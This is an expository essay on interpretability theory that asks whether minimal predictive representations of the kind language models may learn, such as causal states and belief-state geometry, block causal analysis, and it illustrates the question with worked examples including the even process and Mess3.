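# Do minimal predictive representations resist causal interpretation?

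## The question, its terms and the argument to be tested

A predictive representation is a summary of past observations from which a system forecasts future ones. It is minimal when dropping anything more from it would make the forecasts worse. The idea comes from statistics and information theory. It matters for machine learning because large language models are trained to forecast text, and nobody specifies what they should store. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, would like to find causes inside such a network. One worry is that a network under pressure to predict well and store little will blend things that are separate in the world, until nobody can read a causal account from its internals. Other researchers expect compression to have the opposite effect.

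### How a language model predicts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...", where a good model assigns a high probability to "sun". In training, the loss for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth. An optimiser adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss.

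Most language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The numbers a network computes for a particular input are its activations. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed once training ends, activations vary with the input. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. A final step, the unembedding, converts the last version of that vector into probabilities.

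Interpretability researchers search these vectors for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the term still lacks a satisfying formal definition. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Researchers commonly use sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

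A researcher can test whether a quantity is present in a network's activations by training a probe, a simple model that predicts the quantity from them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. If a probe on one layer predicts whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both the layer's activations and the refusal.

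An intervention goes further: the researcher sets an activation by hand, lets the rest of the computation run and looks at the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result as an indirect effect. Take an input $x$, an internal variable $z$ and an output measure $m$, say the probability of refusing. Then

$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)),$$

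where $z_1$ is the value $z$ takes naturally and $z_2$ is the value the researcher puts in its place.

### Entropy, mutual information and sufficient statistics

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an outcome under the best code. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) explains that the average loss in next-token training can't fall below the entropy of the next token given its context, and that a model whose loss is close to this minimum is close to the best possible compressor of the text. Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable saves in reporting another. A photograph of a fair coin toss provides 1 bit about the toss, and a second, unrelated toss provides 0.

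A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that predicts the target as well as the full data. Chedid's example has two biased coins. The first lands A 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. Someone picks one at random and keeps tossing it. The sequence AAB has probability 0.128 under the first coin and 0.032 under the second, so an observer who has seen it should assign probability 0.8 to the first coin. The chance of another A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The order of the tosses doesn't affect this forecast. If $s$ is the number of As minus the number of Bs, the odds in favour of the first coin are $4^s$, so $s$ alone determines the chance of another A.

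The complete record of tosses is also sufficient, and so is the pair of counts, but $s$ is the *minimal* sufficient statistic. It can be computed from either of the others, and merging any two of its values would lose predictive information because different values give different forecasts.

Chedid also calculates how much such a loss of information worsens prediction. Suppose two equally common contexts require forecasts of 90/10 and 10/90, and a network gives both the same internal summary. The best forecast from that summary is 50/50, which raises the average prediction loss by 0.368 nats, or about half a bit. No later layer can undo this increase. In general, the increase equals the conditional mutual information between the next token and the full context given the summary, which is zero exactly when the summary is sufficient.

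A representation can be sufficient for predicting the next token or for predicting the whole future. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, defines sufficiency for the next token only, and notes that sufficiency for several future tokens is a stronger condition. Suppose the tenth symbol of every sequence repeats the first. A summary made at position five can leave out the first symbol and still forecast position six perfectly, but it must keep that symbol to forecast the whole future. Causal states, the classes of pasts that share one forecast of the entire future, satisfy the stronger condition.

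### Four meanings of "minimal"

The coin counter $s$ is minimal in that it makes the fewest distinctions between histories. It groups two histories together exactly when they have the same forecast.

Minimality can also be measured in bits. *Constrained latent state modeling* (2026) defines the size of a summary as its mutual information with the past. This measure often agrees with counting distinctions. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) compares an eight-state and a four-state summary of a simulated process. Both predict the next step equally well, but the four-state summary holds less information about the past (1.3378, compared with 1.7356). The two measures can disagree once small errors are allowed. In the coin example, leads of 10 and 11 give forecasts that differ by less than one part in a million. An exact minimal statistic still distinguishes these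 leads, but the information bottleneck, a method that trades the size of a code in bits against how well it predicts, could merge them with almost no loss of predictive accuracy.

A predictor may need fewer dimensions than distinctions. Take a three-letter alphabet in which the last letter settles the forecast for the next one, and let the three forecasts be (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). A predictor needs three distinctions here but only one dimension, because the forecasts lie on a line, a condition Hong states for the general case. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two representations preserve exactly the same predictive information but differ greatly in dimension. The data come from five independent three-dimensional processes running side by side. A joint representation, which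 stores a distribution over all combinations, takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored one, with a separate subspace for each process, takes 5 × 2 = 10.

The last meaning is shortest description. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a string of a thousand repetitions of "01" is simple despite its length. By this standard, the coin counter is simpler than a table of a hundred states with arbitrary transition probabilities. The counter can take unlimited values, but its rule is short (add one for A, subtract one for B), whereas a description of the table has to list the probabilities. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks by adding the length of the description of the parts to the length of the description of the wiring between them.

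So "the minimal representation" can refer to four different objects. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how far one can shrink a simulated world for testing AI agents. They note that the model with the lowest entropy need not be the one with the fewest states, although the two coincide for models that contain only information from the past. They also show that some models shrink further if their internal "probabilities" may be negative, but nobody can sample state sequences from the resulting models, which they regard as largely uninterpretable.

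### Two meanings of "causal interpretation"

A causal interpretation of a network might be a claim about the world that the network's internals reveal, such as that smoking causes cancer. It might instead be a claim about the network, such as that a particular internal variable causes a particular output. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) draws this distinction and illustrates the danger of mixing the two with a model that predicts stroke risk from age, profession, exercise habits and body-mass index. The model gives one person a 15 per cent risk. Even if that figure is exactly right, and an explanation tool correctly reports how much each input contributed, it would be foolish to plan a treatment from the report. Changing one of these factors in real life tends to change the others, and the model may be using a correlation that disappears when someone acts on it.

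A bank's loan model is a subtler case because it does cause the bank's decision. If the model counts pets in an applicant's favour, buying a dog may get someone the loan, but it won't make them more likely to repay it.

The two meanings also require different evidence. A researcher with access to a network can set any activation to any value and rerun the computation repeatedly. Researchers mostly can't run such experiments on the processes that produced the training text. Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are what goes with what, what happens if someone changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. A probe provides evidence on the lowest rung, and evidence from one rung doesn't justify claims on the next.

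### The argument in three premises

The worry can be written as an argument.

1. Training on prediction pushes a network toward a minimal sufficient representation.
2. Such a representation entangles factors that are separate.
3. An entangled representation defeats causal analysis.

Premise 1 covers both sufficiency and minimality, but low loss requires only sufficiency, or something near it. Chedid splits a model's excess loss into the information missing from the representation and the error of the part that reads it, and storing superfluous information adds to neither. Hong constructs an extreme case in which a model predicts the next token as well as possible while its hidden state also carries a random walk that the unembedding ignores. Any pressure toward minimality must therefore come from something other than low loss, perhaps from limited capacity or from the way optimisers search.

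The evidence for such a push is mixed. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracks language models through pre-training and finds that a 7-billion-parameter model first gains information about its outputs and then loses information about its inputs, moving toward the bottleneck's theoretical limit. A 1-billion-parameter model behaved quite differently. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress history into a compact state, because attention lets each position look up information at earlier positions whenever it becomes relevant. In the ten-symbol example above, position five need not store the first symbol if position nine can look it up. The two findings may be compatible, since the first concerns bits averaged over a whole model and the second concerns what a single position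 must contain.

In premise 2, a representation is entangled when changing one coordinate changes several factors at once. The coin counter illustrates why compression might cause this, since it combines two counts into one number from which neither can be recovered. Entanglement can also arise without compression. Hong proves that multiplying the final hidden vector by any invertible matrix leaves the token probabilities unchanged, provided the unembedding changes to match. If one axis tracked sentiment and another tracked topic, a suitable matrix would give an equally good predictor in which both axes carry a mixture of the two. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that pressure toward a small code favors the mixed version, even though predictive accuracy favors neither.

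Premise 3 is vague until "defeats" is defined. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) offers two tests for whether features are separate under steering, which means pushing a network's activations along a feature's direction. Features are disjoint if their effects on the output don't interact, so that the result of steering both is predictable from steering each alone. They are independent if steering one doesn't change how the network uses the other concepts. Failing either test makes causal analysis harder but not impossible. The premise's meaning also depends on the sense of "causal". A researcher might trace every cause inside an entangled network and still learn nothing about causes in the world.

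The argument also requires its terms to keep the same meaning throughout. Evidence that training reduces the number of bits supports premise 1 in one sense of "minimal". If the case for premise 2 concerns the number of dimensions, it uses a different sense, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises.

### Two rival views

The opposing view is that minimality makes a representation canonical, and therefore easier to interpret. A larger network might store the same prediction in many ways, whereas the smallest version can store it in fewer. Rosas and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim for world models that contain only information from the past. Merging all the states that behave alike in any such model always produces the same machine, up to the names of its states. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) comes closer to denying premise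 2 directly. It proves that in minimal representations organised around which actions an agent takes, the neurons that several combinations of actions share are disentangled from the rest.

Gauderis and colleagues defend a broader version, in which compression removes redundancy and isolates a network's core mechanisms. To argue that the isolated mechanisms are understandable, they rely on an explicit conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its domain. They grant that a concise description need not be easy to read. For example, replacing a large linear component with a small non-linear one might shorten the description of the network but lengthen the explanation a person needs. On their account, compression helps only when the description shrinks by at least as much as the explanation grows.

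A third view is that the problem lies in identifiability, meaning whether the available evidence fixes an answer up to harmless relabelling. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method that relies on that variation can tell them apart, whatever the network's capacity. Explanations of a network's own workings face a similar problem, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) urges researchers to ask whether the mechanism they have found is the only one that fits. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise the question for causal abstraction, the practice of matching a network to a simpler causal model so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. Gauderis and colleagues summarise the difficulty by saying that any explanation can be mapped onto any network without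 the assumption that the network represents things linearly.

The three views imply different results when someone compresses a network further without hurting its forecasts. If the three-premise argument is right, causes should become harder to find in the network. On the canonical view, they should become easier to find, at least if the network is made smaller in the right way. If identifiability is the real obstacle, compression alone should do little to reveal them, and progress should come from new interventions, more varied data or stronger assumptions.

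## Causal states, the smallest summary of the past that predicts as well as the whole

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how processes store information, has the most developed mathematics for the view that minimality makes a representation canonical. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (Crutchfield, 2017) traces the field to a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young and reduces it to one rule: never distinguish two histories that lead to the same predictions. This rule produces causal states, which are as close as anyone has come to specifying precisely what a minimal predictor must contain.

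### Grouping pasts by their forecasts

Take a process that produces an endless sequence of symbols, with statistics that don't change over time. Two pasts $p$ and $p'$ are equivalent when they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

$$p \sim p' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid p) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid p') \ \text{ for futures of every length.}$$

A causal state is a class of pasts that all give the same forecast of the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, picture the construction as repeated splitting. They group pasts by their forecast for the next symbol, then split any group whose members give different forecasts for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this process. "Causal" here means only that one state regularly leads to another, because the construction involves no interventions.

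A causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Two pasts in the same causal state give the same probabilities for every continuation, including those that begin with the symbol that arrives next, so they still give the same predictions after it arrives. A predictor can therefore discard the past and keep only the current causal state and a table of transitions. The causal states and their transitions make up the ε-machine. Models in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state are called unifilar.

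The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal state,

$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of time the process spends in state $i$. It measures how many bits about the past an optimal predictor holds on average, which isn't the same as how random the process is. Independent tosses of a coin have one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits, because no past helps. The sequence 010101... has two causal states and a complexity of 1 bit, although it is perfectly predictable.

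### The even process

The even process is a standard small example. It is a source of 0s and 1s in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. In state A it emits 0 and stays, or emits 1 and moves to state B, with probability 1/2 each. In state B it always emits 1 and returns to A. A typical stretch is 0110011110. Once an observer has seen a 0, they can track the state by counting the 1s since the last 0. An even count means the process is in A, and an odd count means it is in B.

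A and B are causal states because their forecasts differ. The next symbol is 0 half the time from A and never from B. The process enters B only from A, on half of its visits there, so $\pi_B = \pi_A/2$. Since the two shares add up to 1, $\pi_A = 2/3$ and $\pi_B = 1/3$, and

$$C_\mu = \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

So a predictor of the even process needs less than one bit of memory. Yet Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, point out that no finite-order Markov chain, which forecasts from the last $k$ symbols, can represent it. For any $k$, a past ending in a 0 followed by $k$ 1s has the same last $k$ symbols as one ending in a 0 followed by $k+1$ 1s, but one leaves the process in state A and the other in state B. Increasing $k$ makes this ambiguity rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

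A window of ten symbols predicts almost as well as the whole past, losing less than 0.01 bits per step on average. The window contains only 1s about once in 32 steps. The best available forecast is then a 1/3 chance of a 0, when the true probability is either 1/2 or zero, and the loss on those steps is about a quarter of a bit. Finite windows also use memory inefficiently. *Inferring Pattern and Disorder in Close-Packed Structures from X-ray Diffraction Studies*, which applies these methods to the stacking of layers in crystals, reconstructs the even process with a model limited to a range of three symbols. The resulting machine has a complexity of 1.92 bits, against 0.92 for the true one, so it stores about twice as much information and still predicts worse.

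Statistical complexity doesn't measure how far back the stored information comes from. The golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. Like the even process, it has two causal states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and so the same statistical complexity of 0.918 bits, but the last symbol alone determines its state. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) treats the even process as markedly more complex in this respect because its dependencies have unlimited range.

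The processes also differ in how much of their memory is about the future. For the even process, the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future equals the full 0.918 bits. For the golden mean process, Barnett and Crutchfield give about 0.25 bits, even though its minimal predictor also has to store 0.918 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that this shared information can never exceed the statistical complexity. A minimal predictor may thus store more information than it conveys about the future, so when an information bottleneck penalizes every stored bit, giving up some accuracy can improve its objective.

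### Why no other summary is better

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique. They do this by comparing causal states with an arbitrary function of the past.

No summary of the past can forecast better than the past itself. Causal states forecast equally well because each state has, by construction, the same forecast as every past in it. They are therefore sufficient for prediction.

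Causal states are minimal because any summary that predicts as well must keep them distinct. If a summary gives the same value to pasts from two different causal states, its forecast for that value is a weighted average of two different forecasts. Entropy is strictly concave, so this average always leaves more uncertainty than knowing which forecast applies. In the even process, a summary that merged A and B would give 0 a probability of 1/3 every time, leaving 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Tracking the state leaves 1 bit in A and none in B, or 0.667 bits on average.

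Every value of a successful rival must therefore lie inside a single causal state, leaving aside pasts that have zero probability, though the rival may split a causal state into smaller pieces. The causal state is then a function of the rival's value. Since this holds for every successful rival, the causal state is a minimal sufficient statistic. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so no equally good predictor stores fewer than $C_\mu$ bits.

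To prove uniqueness, suppose the rival predicts equally well and has the same entropy as the causal states. Any further distinction it made inside a causal state would add entropy, so it makes none. Each causal state then corresponds to one value of the rival, and the two summaries differ only in their labels. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) gives the modern form of the result, which is that a process has exactly one minimal unifilar model, the ε-machine.

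The theorems assume discrete symbols, discrete time, unchanging statistics, exactly known probabilities and a predictor whose only information is the past. The proof of uniqueness also compares two entropies, so it assumes that both are finite, which is false for some very simple sources.

### From hidden states to beliefs

So far the states have been groups of observed pasts. Modellers often start instead with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random and emits symbols as it changes. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can compute a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far.

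Write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$. For each symbol $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. When $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer had assigned to $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The old belief and the new symbol fix the new belief, so the beliefs always form a unifilar model, even when the hidden states do not.

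In the even process, an observer who has seen nothing assigns probabilities (2/3, 1/3) to states A and B. A first 1 moves this belief to (1/2, 1/2), and a second moves it back to (2/3, 1/3). The belief keeps alternating between these two until the first 0 moves it to (1, 0). From then on, the observer always knows the current state. The uncertain beliefs are therefore transient, while the certain ones recur and coincide with the causal states.

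Two beliefs can give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer joins at an unknown point. If the first two symbols are 01, the next is the random bit and the one after that is certainly 0. If they are 10, the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is 1 with probability 3/4. A predictor that stored only next-symbol forecasts could not distinguish these two situations, so it would predict the later symbol less accurately.

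### When a small source needs a large predictor

In the even process, the predictor is the same size as the source. It is larger for a slightly different source with two hidden states, "quiet" and "ready". In the quiet state, the source always emits 0 and moves to ready with probability 1/2. In the ready state, it either emits 0 and stays or emits 1 and returns to quiet, each with probability 1/2. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, show that the predictor's beliefs about the hidden state form an infinite sequence.

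After a 1, the observer knows that the source is quiet. After $n$ further 0s, the update rule gives a probability of $n/(n+1)$ that it is ready, and so the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is

$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)} = 0,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac38,\ \ldots$$

No two of these forecasts are equal, so each value of $n$ is a separate causal state. The best predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, although the source has only two. This happens because a 0 from the quiet state can leave the source in either state, and the symbol doesn't show which. The source is always in one definite state, but the observer must keep track of the uncertainty about which one it is. The complexity is still modest. The state with count $n$ occurs with probability $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$, which gives about 2.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the hidden state.

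The Mess3 process, on which Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, is a harder case. It has three hidden states and three letters. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The source then emits the letter that belongs to its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The matrix for the letter A is the product of these two steps, the change of state and then the chance that each new state emits an A:

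$$T^{(A)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}$$

For B and C, the 0.85 moves to the second or third place on the diagonal.

Suppose an observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and sees an A, which changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The observer then sees a B. The hidden state may have changed between the two letters, so the observer first lowers the probability of state 1 to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725 and raises those of states 2 and 3 to 0.11375 each. Multiplying by the chance that each state emits a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. These sum to 0.1632, the probability of seeing a B, and dividing by the sum gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). If the letters had come in the order BA, the first two numbers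 would be swapped, so a Mess3 observer can't ignore the order of the letters as the coin-tossing observer of the previous section could ignore the order of the tosses.

No letter determines the hidden state with certainty. After a B, each A in an unbroken run raises the probability of state 1, which approaches about 0.989 but never reaches it. Each run length therefore leads to a different belief about the hidden state, so there are infinitely many beliefs.

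No two of these beliefs give the same forecast, so none is redundant. If the current probability of state 1 is $\eta_1$, the chance that the next letter is an A is about $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$, and the same formula holds for state 2 and B, and for state 3 and C. The next-letter forecast therefore determines the belief exactly, so different beliefs correspond to different causal states.

### The fractal in the triangle

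A belief over three hidden states consists of three non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete ignorance. For each letter of Mess3, the update rule maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near that letter's corner. A second letter shrinks the copies again. After $n$ letters there are $3^n$ copies, and the beliefs that remain possible after an infinitely long past form a fractal, a pattern with similar detail at every scale.

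Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, show how the pattern changes with the two numbers that define the source. When each state emits its own letter with probability 0.79 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.11, the three copies do not overlap. Two pasts that differ in any letter, however long ago, then end at different points. There are as many such pasts as there are real numbers, so even an infinite list could not contain all the causal states. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes Mess3 as a process with uncountably many causal states and recovers their arrangement approximately from data alone.

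Like Mess3, finite hidden sources generally require an infinite set of beliefs, a discovery Jurgens and Crutchfield credit to the mathematician David Blackwell in the 1950s. According to *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020), sources whose hidden states aren't unifilar have uncountably many beliefs, with few exceptions.

The Cantor machine, which Jurgens and Crutchfield construct in the 2020 paper, is an exception that shows why the check on forecasts matters. It has two hidden states, and an observer's possible beliefs about them form a Cantor set, the fractal left by repeatedly cutting the middle out of line segments. But both states emit a given symbol with the same probability, so the observer makes the same forecast whatever the belief, and the process is just a biased coin.

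| Source | Hidden states | Recurrent beliefs | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor machine | 2 | uncountably many | 1 | 0 bits |
| Even process | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.918 bits |
| Quiet-ready source | 2 | infinitely many, one per count | infinitely many, one per count | about 2.7 bits |
| Mess3 | 3 | uncountably many | uncountably many | infinite |

When the statistical complexity is infinite, the number of bits stored no longer distinguishes the causal states from other sufficient summaries. They are still the coarsest sufficient summary, because any summary that gives the right forecasts determines the causal state. To compare such processes, Jurgens and Crutchfield divide the triangle into a grid and measure how the entropy of the occupied cell grows as the cells shrink. Each halving of the cell width adds roughly a fixed number of bits. That number, the statistical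 complexity dimension, is at most 2 for a source with three hidden states.

The number of causal states can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. If each state of the Mess3 family emitted all three letters with probability exactly 1/3, the letters would carry no information and the process would have one causal state. If those probabilities changed very slightly, it would have uncountably many. But the beliefs would all lie in a tiny region near the centre, and a predictor that ignored the differences between them would predict almost as well.

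### A unique grouping without coordinates or parts

The uniqueness theorem supports the view that minimality favours legibility. If two predictors forecast the whole future perfectly and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must group pasts in the same way, whatever their architecture. This grouping depends only on the data, so it gives researchers a target before they examine the network.

Generators have no such guarantee. In the 2020 paper, Jurgens and Crutchfield find two different versions of the two-state quiet-ready source that produce exactly the same process. In one, the source leaves the quiet state with probability 1/2 per step and the ready state with probability 2/3. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. The gap between successive 1s is the time spent quiet plus the time spent ready, so the swap doesn't change how the gaps are distributed. No amount of output could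 distinguish the two sources, and they have the same ε-machine.

The same example shows that the theorem fixes little beyond the grouping. After a 1 and then a single 0, an observer using the first model assigns probability 1/2 to the source being ready, and an observer using the second assigns 2/3. Both forecast a 1 next with probability 1/3, so they are in the same causal state but describe it with different coordinates. Shai and colleagues note that every process has a canonical vector space, made up of probability distributions over its possible futures, in which one forecast can meaningfully be called a mixture of two others. But that space has many possible sets of axes, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't pick out the one a researcher would find meaningful.

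The theorem also doesn't divide the state into parts. Two independent even processes running side by side have four joint causal states and a complexity of 1.837 bits, twice that of one process. One network might store two binary digits, each recording whether one of the processes is in state B. Another might keep the first digit but use the second to record whether the two processes are in the same state. Both codes group pasts identically and are equally small. In the second code, though, flipping the first digit while holding the other fixed changes the state of both processes, so the code is entangled. A researcher who wrote out the complete ε-machine could discover the independence by checking that the transition probabilities multiply, but this takes more analysis than finding the minimal representation.

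This weakens two of the argument's three premises. Premise 1 is that training pushes a network toward a minimal sufficient representation, but for Mess3 such a representation distinguishes uncountably many classes of pasts and stores infinitely many bits. It is small only in the other two senses, since it needs two dimensions and two numbers specify the source. A network with finite precision can at best approximate it, and the uniqueness theorem covers only exact predictors, so two approximations with the same small error may well divide pasts differently. Premise 2 is that a minimal representation is entangled, but a partition of pasts is neither entangled nor separated until someone assigns coordinates to its classes. The two codes for the paired even processes are equally minimal, yet only one mixes the processes. Any general tendency toward the mixed code would have to come from something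 other than minimality in this sense, such as the network's architecture, how it learns, or a different measure of size.

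## What a predictive state says about causes in the world

Causal states group pasts by what tends to follow them. Shalizi and Crutchfield, the physicists who developed the theory, write that they use causality only in "the weakest" sense "one can use mathematically". They take this sense from the philosopher David Hume, for whom one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first. Since "always" rarely holds in a random process, they substitute a fixed probability distribution over what comes next. They call the result purely phenomenological, meaning that it describes regularities in the observations, not what produces them.

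Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) state in *Causal blankets* that only observations covering the whole system guarantee that causal states support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had something been different. Otherwise they recommend interpreting the states in the sense introduced by the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. This can be true even when neither series influences the other.

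### Two weather systems with the same forecasts

Suppose a barometer reads low on half of all mornings, independently from day to day. Storms follow low readings with probability 0.8 and high readings with probability 0.1. A record that alternates between readings and weather has three causal states. One follows a low reading, one follows a high reading, and the third follows the day's weather, when the two readings are equally likely to come next.

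At least two models fit this record. In the first, the reading causes the storm. In the second, a hidden variable, air pressure, causes both the reading and the storm. The pressure is low on half of all mornings, the barometer measures it exactly, and storms depend on the pressure alone. Every sequence of readings and weather has the same probability under both models, so they have the same causal states and the same ε-machine.

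Now someone holds the needle at "low" every morning. If the reading causes storms, there will be a storm on 80 per cent of days. If pressure causes them, holding the needle leaves the pressure as it was, and

$$\Pr(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45.$$

Models in which both the reading and the pressure affect storms give other answers. On half of the mornings the needle would have read low anyway, so holding it there changes nothing, and those mornings contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total probability of a storm. The record doesn't show what a low reading would have done on the other half, so their contribution could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The record is therefore compatible with every answer from 0.4 to 0.9.

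If the barometer sometimes stuck, recording the pressure would help, because storms would follow the pressure whatever the needle showed, and the two models would make different forecasts. But if the needle always matched the pressure, we couldn't separate their effects even with a complete record. Joshi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with sentiment and topic when the two always change together.

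An ε-machine can regenerate the statistics of its process exactly, so anyone who could draw a causal conclusion from the statistics of the full record could also draw it from the ε-machine. Compression therefore causes none of these problems, and the answer to the question about the needle was already missing from the full record.

### The predictive-causal gap

A more worrying possibility is that prediction draws a representation away from causes even when they are in plain view. Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues that it does. Liu divides the state of a simulated world into a "system" $s$, which the modeller cares about, and an "environment" $e$, which is everything else. The state changes by a fixed linear rule plus random noise. An encoder compresses the state into a single number, $y = w_s s + w_e e$, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and a second step predicts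 the next value of $y$ from the current one. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction, which works out as

$$R = \operatorname{Var}(y)\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive values of $y$.

Liu proves that for some stable worlds, every linear encoder with the lowest loss gives more weight to the environment than to the system, $s$. Allowing more complicated encoders can only reduce the lowest achievable loss, so Liu concludes that added capacity will never make an encoder that reads only $s$ the best one. To test this on neural networks, Liu trained small encoders on 539 worlds with five random starts each, for a total of 2,695 runs. Liu measured success by "causal fidelity", the share of the encoder's sensitivity that goes to $s$. It averaged 0.49 and exceeded 0.70 in only 2.5 per cent of runs.

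The worked example behind the theorem gives a different picture. Its world follows the rule

$$s_{t+1} = 0.05\,s_t - 0.90\,e_t + \text{noise}, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.98\,e_t + \text{noise},$$

with noise variances of 0.05 and 0.10. The environment drifts slowly and drives the system. Liu finds the lowest loss at an angle of 43.7° from the system axis, which means weights of about 0.723 on the system and 0.691 on the environment. So the best encoder here weights the system slightly *more*, and the example doesn't support the clause about the environment. The formal version of the theorem in Liu's supplement omits that clause.

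Nor does this encoder track anything predictable. Putting its weights into the rule gives

$$y_{t+1} \approx 0.036\,s_t + 0.026\,e_t + \text{noise}.$$

The environment affects $y$ both directly and through the system, and these two effects (+0.677 and −0.651) almost cancel. The remaining variation in $y$ is nearly all fresh noise. Successive values have a correlation of only 0.044, so knowing one removes about 0.2 per cent of the variance of the next. The loss is low because $y$ hardly varies.

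| Encoder | Weights on $s$ and $e$ | Variance of $y$ | Correlation of successive values | Variance predicted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System only | 1, 0 | 2.312 | 0.962 | 92% | 0.174 |
| Environment only | 0, 1 | 2.525 | 0.980 | 96% | 0.100 |
| Lowest loss | 0.723, 0.691 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.2% | 0.074 |
| Highest correlation | −0.48, 0.88 | about 4.4 | 0.987 | 97% | about 0.12 |

The theorem's full statement is still true, but a trivial case is enough to prove it. If both variables are pure noise and the environment's noise is weaker, the loss favours the environment, although neither variable is predictable.

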